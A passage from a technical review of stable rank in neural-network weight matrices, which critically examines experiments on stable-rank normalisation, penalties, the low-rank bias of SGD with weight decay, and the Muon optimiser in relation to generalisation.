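The benefit also depends on the training recipe. ResNet-110 trained with weight decay at a tenth of the usual learning rate reached 71.35% accuracy with spectral normalisation alone, 70.6% with either version of the constraint, and 70.4% with ordinary training.

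### Random labels and image generators

Sanyal and colleagues also trained networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, where a network can only memorise. They count a higher training error as better, because it means less memorisation. For ResNet-110 after 200 passes through the data, the training errors were:

| | Ordinary training | Spectral normalisation | Constraint, $c=0.5$ | Constraint, $c=0.3$ |
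|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 10.56 ± 2.32% | 11.13 ± 2.56% | 12.02 ± 1.77% | 11.87 ± 0.57% |
| Without weight decay | 13.49 ± 1.93% | 17.22 ± 1.94% | 17.71 ± 2.30% | 19.04 ± 4.53% |

The averages rise as expected, but the spreads overlap so much that the table is weak evidence for any effect of stable rank beyond that of spectral normalisation. The effect is also small. The error on new images is about 99% for every method, so with weight decay the gap only falls from about 88 to 87 percentage points.

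The differences were larger for the wide residual network, whose training error after 50 passes was 1.2% with ordinary training, 17.2% with spectral normalisation and 29.0% with the constraint at $c=0.3$. But a network that has memorised less after 50 passes may have less capacity or may be learning more slowly, and the test can't distinguish the two unless training continues until the error stops falling.

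The same paper applies the method to generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator learns to tell real images from those produced by a generator. Constraining the discriminator usually improved the generated images. On CIFAR-10, with $c=0.7$, the Inception score (higher is better) rose from 8.22 to 8.53 and the Fréchet Inception distance (lower is better) fell from 20.67 to 19.83. On CIFAR-100, the distance improved from 23.2 to 19.55, but the Inception score worsened from 9.04 to 8.85. Too low a target again did harm. At $c=0.1$, the discriminator could no longer tell real images from generated ones, and image quality dropped sharply. These scores measure image quality, so they provide little evidence about a classifier's generalisation gap.

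### Adding stable rank to the training objective

Instead of fixing the stable rank, one can add a penalty proportional to the sum of the layers' stable ranks to the quantity that training minimises. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this, along with versions that weaken during training or switch off once the sum is low enough. These are some of their test accuracies, in percent:

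| Network and data | No penalty | Weight decay | Penalty on spectral norms | Penalty on stable ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 89.19 | 89.44 | 89.27 | 89.48 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 54.97 | 55.56 | 55.27 | 55.82 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.65 | 93.15 | 92.78 | 93.19 |

The stable-rank penalty gives higher test accuracy than no penalty in each case, but its advantage over weight decay is at most 0.26 percentage points. For ResNet-18 the advantage is 0.04 points, which is four of the 10,000 test images and less than the standard errors. The comparison may also favour the stable-rank penalty, because Xiao and colleagues varied its strength across the three rows but kept the strength of weight decay fixed. The tables give only test accuracy, so they don't show whether the generalisation gap shrank.

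Xiao and colleagues justify the penalty with the stable-rank bound, but the penalty doesn't keep the spectral norms small. For $D$, a small gradient descent step on the penalty raises the singular value of 10 by ten times as much as it lowers each singular value of 1. This increases the spectral norm and leaves the Frobenius norm almost unchanged, so the penalty can loosen the bound unless the margin grows enough to compensate.

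### Why ordinary training already lowers the rank

Standard training often produces weight matrices close to low rank, even without a rank constraint. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, attribute this to the combination of small batches and weight decay in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few training examples at a time.

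For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank at most 1, because it is the product of a column and a row. A batch of $B$ examples therefore changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most $B$. Weight decay multiplies the old weights by $1-2\mu\lambda$ at each step, where $\mu$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. After $n$ steps, the weights consist of a faded copy of the old matrix, shrunk by $(1-2\mu\lambda)^n$, plus recent updates with a total rank of at most $nB$. Once the weights have roughly stopped growing or shrinking, the faded part is negligible after enough steps. The normalised weight matrix is then within $\epsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

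$$\frac{B\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

For a convolutional layer, the limit also contains the number of positions at which the filter acts.

This limit doesn't grow with the width of the network, but it is usually very large. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is 3.8 million. To get a limit below the width of a layer, Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide with batches of six and strong weight decay. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the limit is then about 7,100.

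The theory's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. In residual networks, fully connected networks and a small vision transformer, the rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates or more weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on it. The rank here is the number of singular values above a thousandth of the largest. This differs from the stable rank, but a layer with few such values must also have a low stable rank.

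The effect of low rank on generalisation was less clear. When Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, and every network fit the training images perfectly, smaller batches gave both lower rank and higher test accuracy. However, batch size could have caused both. They call the effect "marginal" and consider low rank "probably not necessary" for generalisation.

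The proof also makes no assumption about the data, so the limit is the same for real and random labels. The limit alone can't explain why a network trained on real labels generalises and one trained on random labels doesn't.

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, aim for a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a squared-error loss. They show that if the gradient on every possible batch is small after training, the first weight matrix is close to a matrix of rank 1, or rank 2 if the weight decay varies in strength between examples. If all batch gradients are exactly zero and the decay is constant, swapping one example in a batch for another leaves the gradient at zero. Every example must therefore contribute the same rank-one matrix, and the weight matrix must be a multiple of it.

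The exact condition is too strong to be useful. Each row of an example's gradient matrix is a multiple of that input, so two inputs that point in different directions can share a gradient matrix only if it is zero, and the weight matrix would then be zero too. The approximate version avoids this, but its guarantee is weak. In the paper's experiment on house prices, with batches of 16 and the strongest decay, the largest batch gradient had a norm of nearly 12. The paper's formula then guarantees only that the weights are within about 380 of a rank-one matrix, whereas a random matrix of the same size whose entries have standard deviation 0.1 has a norm of only 26.

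The measurements by Chen and colleagues are more informative. On MNIST, the stable rank of the first layer fell from about 600 to about 1 as they increased the weight decay from 0.00001 to 1, and the gap in squared error was smallest at the strongest decay. The training error also rose, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the network fitted the training data less well, as with AlexNet. They also plot the absolute value of the gap, which dips towards zero wherever the gap changes sign, so the lowest point on the curve need not mark the best network.

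### When the bias is absent

Weight decay may be necessary for the effect. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, studied gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) without weight decay, on networks with two hidden units that had to fit two points exactly. For almost any two inputs, a solution exists whose first weight matrix has rank 1. The matrix's two rows point in opposite directions, so each unit responds to only one input.

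Gradient flow doesn't find a solution with stable rank 1 if the two inputs are between 90 and 180 degrees apart, their target vectors point along different lines and the starting weights are small. Once a unit responds to only one input, its row of the weight matrix moves only along that input. Because the inputs are less than 180 degrees apart, the two rows also end up less than 180 degrees apart. In a simulation, 79 of 288 runs reached almost zero error, and the stable rank stayed well above 1 in all of them.

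By contrast, deep networks tend to have low stable rank if their weights are as small as possible. Suppose that a network with three layers, each with a Frobenius norm of at most 10, fits a set of non-negative target values. Timor and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight network with 30 layers that also fits them has a stable rank of at most about 1.6 per layer, if the layers are alike. For six layers, the limit is 10. Each layer needs a spectral norm of about 1 to pass the signal on, and in a deep network the smallest possible Frobenius norm per layer is also close to 1, so the other singular values must be small. Depth and a penalty on the size of the weights also favour low rank together in the linear networks that Ledent and colleagues build on.

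Here too, a network with a low stable rank may have been trained on random labels. If fitting random labels required Frobenius norms of 1,000 instead of 10, the limit for the 30-layer network would rise only from 1.6 to about 4.

Jiang and colleagues warn that one cannot simply switch off the optimiser's own regularisation. If penalising a measure doesn't improve generalisation, that may be because ordinary training already keeps the measure low. This could explain why the stable-rank penalty hardly improved on weight decay. They add that a penalty can make optimisation harder, in which case its failure is weak evidence about the measure.

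Removing weight decay at least weakens the built-in bias for stable rank. When Sanyal and colleagues did this for ResNet-110 at the low learning rate, test accuracy was 69.2% with ordinary training, 69.0% with spectral normalisation, and 69.1% and 69.3% with the two stable-rank constraints. The constraints made no detectable difference, although they should have had the most room to help in this setting. However, the experiment covers only one architecture, and the low learning rate may have weakened the effect.

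*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) compared regularisers that push weight matrices towards low rank with others that push them towards high rank, and the high-rank ones often gave better results. If ordinary training generalised well because it produced low-rank weights, pushing towards high rank should have done harm. In the same paper, a penalty that steered ResNet-18 towards a somewhat larger total weight norm reached 94.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.06% with weight decay and 93.46% with neither. Weight decay can therefore help for reasons other than making weights small, and regularisers that lower rank may likewise help for reasons other than low rank. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) associates a collapse in rank with too much regularisation, and produces one by penalising weight norms very strongly.

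### Raising the stable rank

Some recent work on language models tries to raise the stable rank. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied training runs that fail when the gradients suddenly explode. In a model with 5 million weights, the stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply just before the failure. Usually every 100 steps, their optimiser replaces a weight matrix with one that has the same Frobenius norm but equal non-zero singular values. Applied to $D$, it would set all 101 singular values to 1.41, raising the stable rank from 2 to 101 and lowering the spectral norm from 10 to 1.41. The optimiser prevented the failures in models of up to 3 billion weights and added less than 7% to the computation.

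Ren and colleagues were testing whether training stays stable, so the result doesn't show better generalisation. They hold the Frobenius norm fixed, so a lower stable rank means a larger spectral norm and can loosen the stable-rank bound. For $d$ similar layers with Frobenius norm $F$ and stable rank $s$, the main factor in the bound is

$$\Pi^2\sum_{i=1}^d\mathrm{sr}(A_i)=d\,F^{2d}s^{1-d}.$$

The norm term in the bound is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum of their stable ranks and divided by the squared margin. In a five-layer network with fixed margins and Frobenius norms, doubling every layer's stable rank divides this term by 16. If the spectral norms are fixed instead of the Frobenius norms, as in stable rank normalisation, doubling the stable ranks doubles the term.

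A low stable rank doesn't guarantee good test accuracy. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) describes training runs that split each weight matrix into its singular values and singular vectors and update only some of these parts. The run that updated only the singular values ended with the lowest stable rank and the lowest test accuracy. Since that run could adjust far fewer parameters, its low accuracy may have had nothing to do with stable rank.

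Some methods for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, treat a higher stable rank as a sign of a richer update. *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025) tracks the stable rank of the low-rank updates that several methods add to a language model with about 3 billion weights. The stable rank quickly fell towards 1 under one competing method but stayed higher under the proposed one. *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (2025), which uses stable rank to decide how large such updates should be, wrongly states that increasing the stable rank lowers the minimum possible noise sensitivity, when it raises that minimum.

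Stable rank also failed to distinguish larger models that overfitted from those that generalised. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) tracked it during ten training runs of language models with 3 billion weights, in the matrix that turns the model's internal signal into a score for each possible next token. Effective rank, a different soft count of directions based on the entropy of the singular values, did separate the two groups for models trained with Muon.

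Muon is a recent optimiser that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so the updates have a high stable rank. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version in linear networks. Gradient descent learns a solution whose complexity grows step by step, while Muon trains faster but loses this preference for simple solutions. In their experiments, Muon struggled to find structure shared by several tasks, and it may be more prone to fitting misleading features. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise from small batches restores step-by-step learning, which favours low-rank solutions during training. However, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon's features are better in both respects than those learned with Adam, a standard optimiser. Changing the optimiser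 changes the whole path of training as well as the rank of the updates, so these comparisons can't show whether a higher or lower stable rank in the final weights would improve generalisation.
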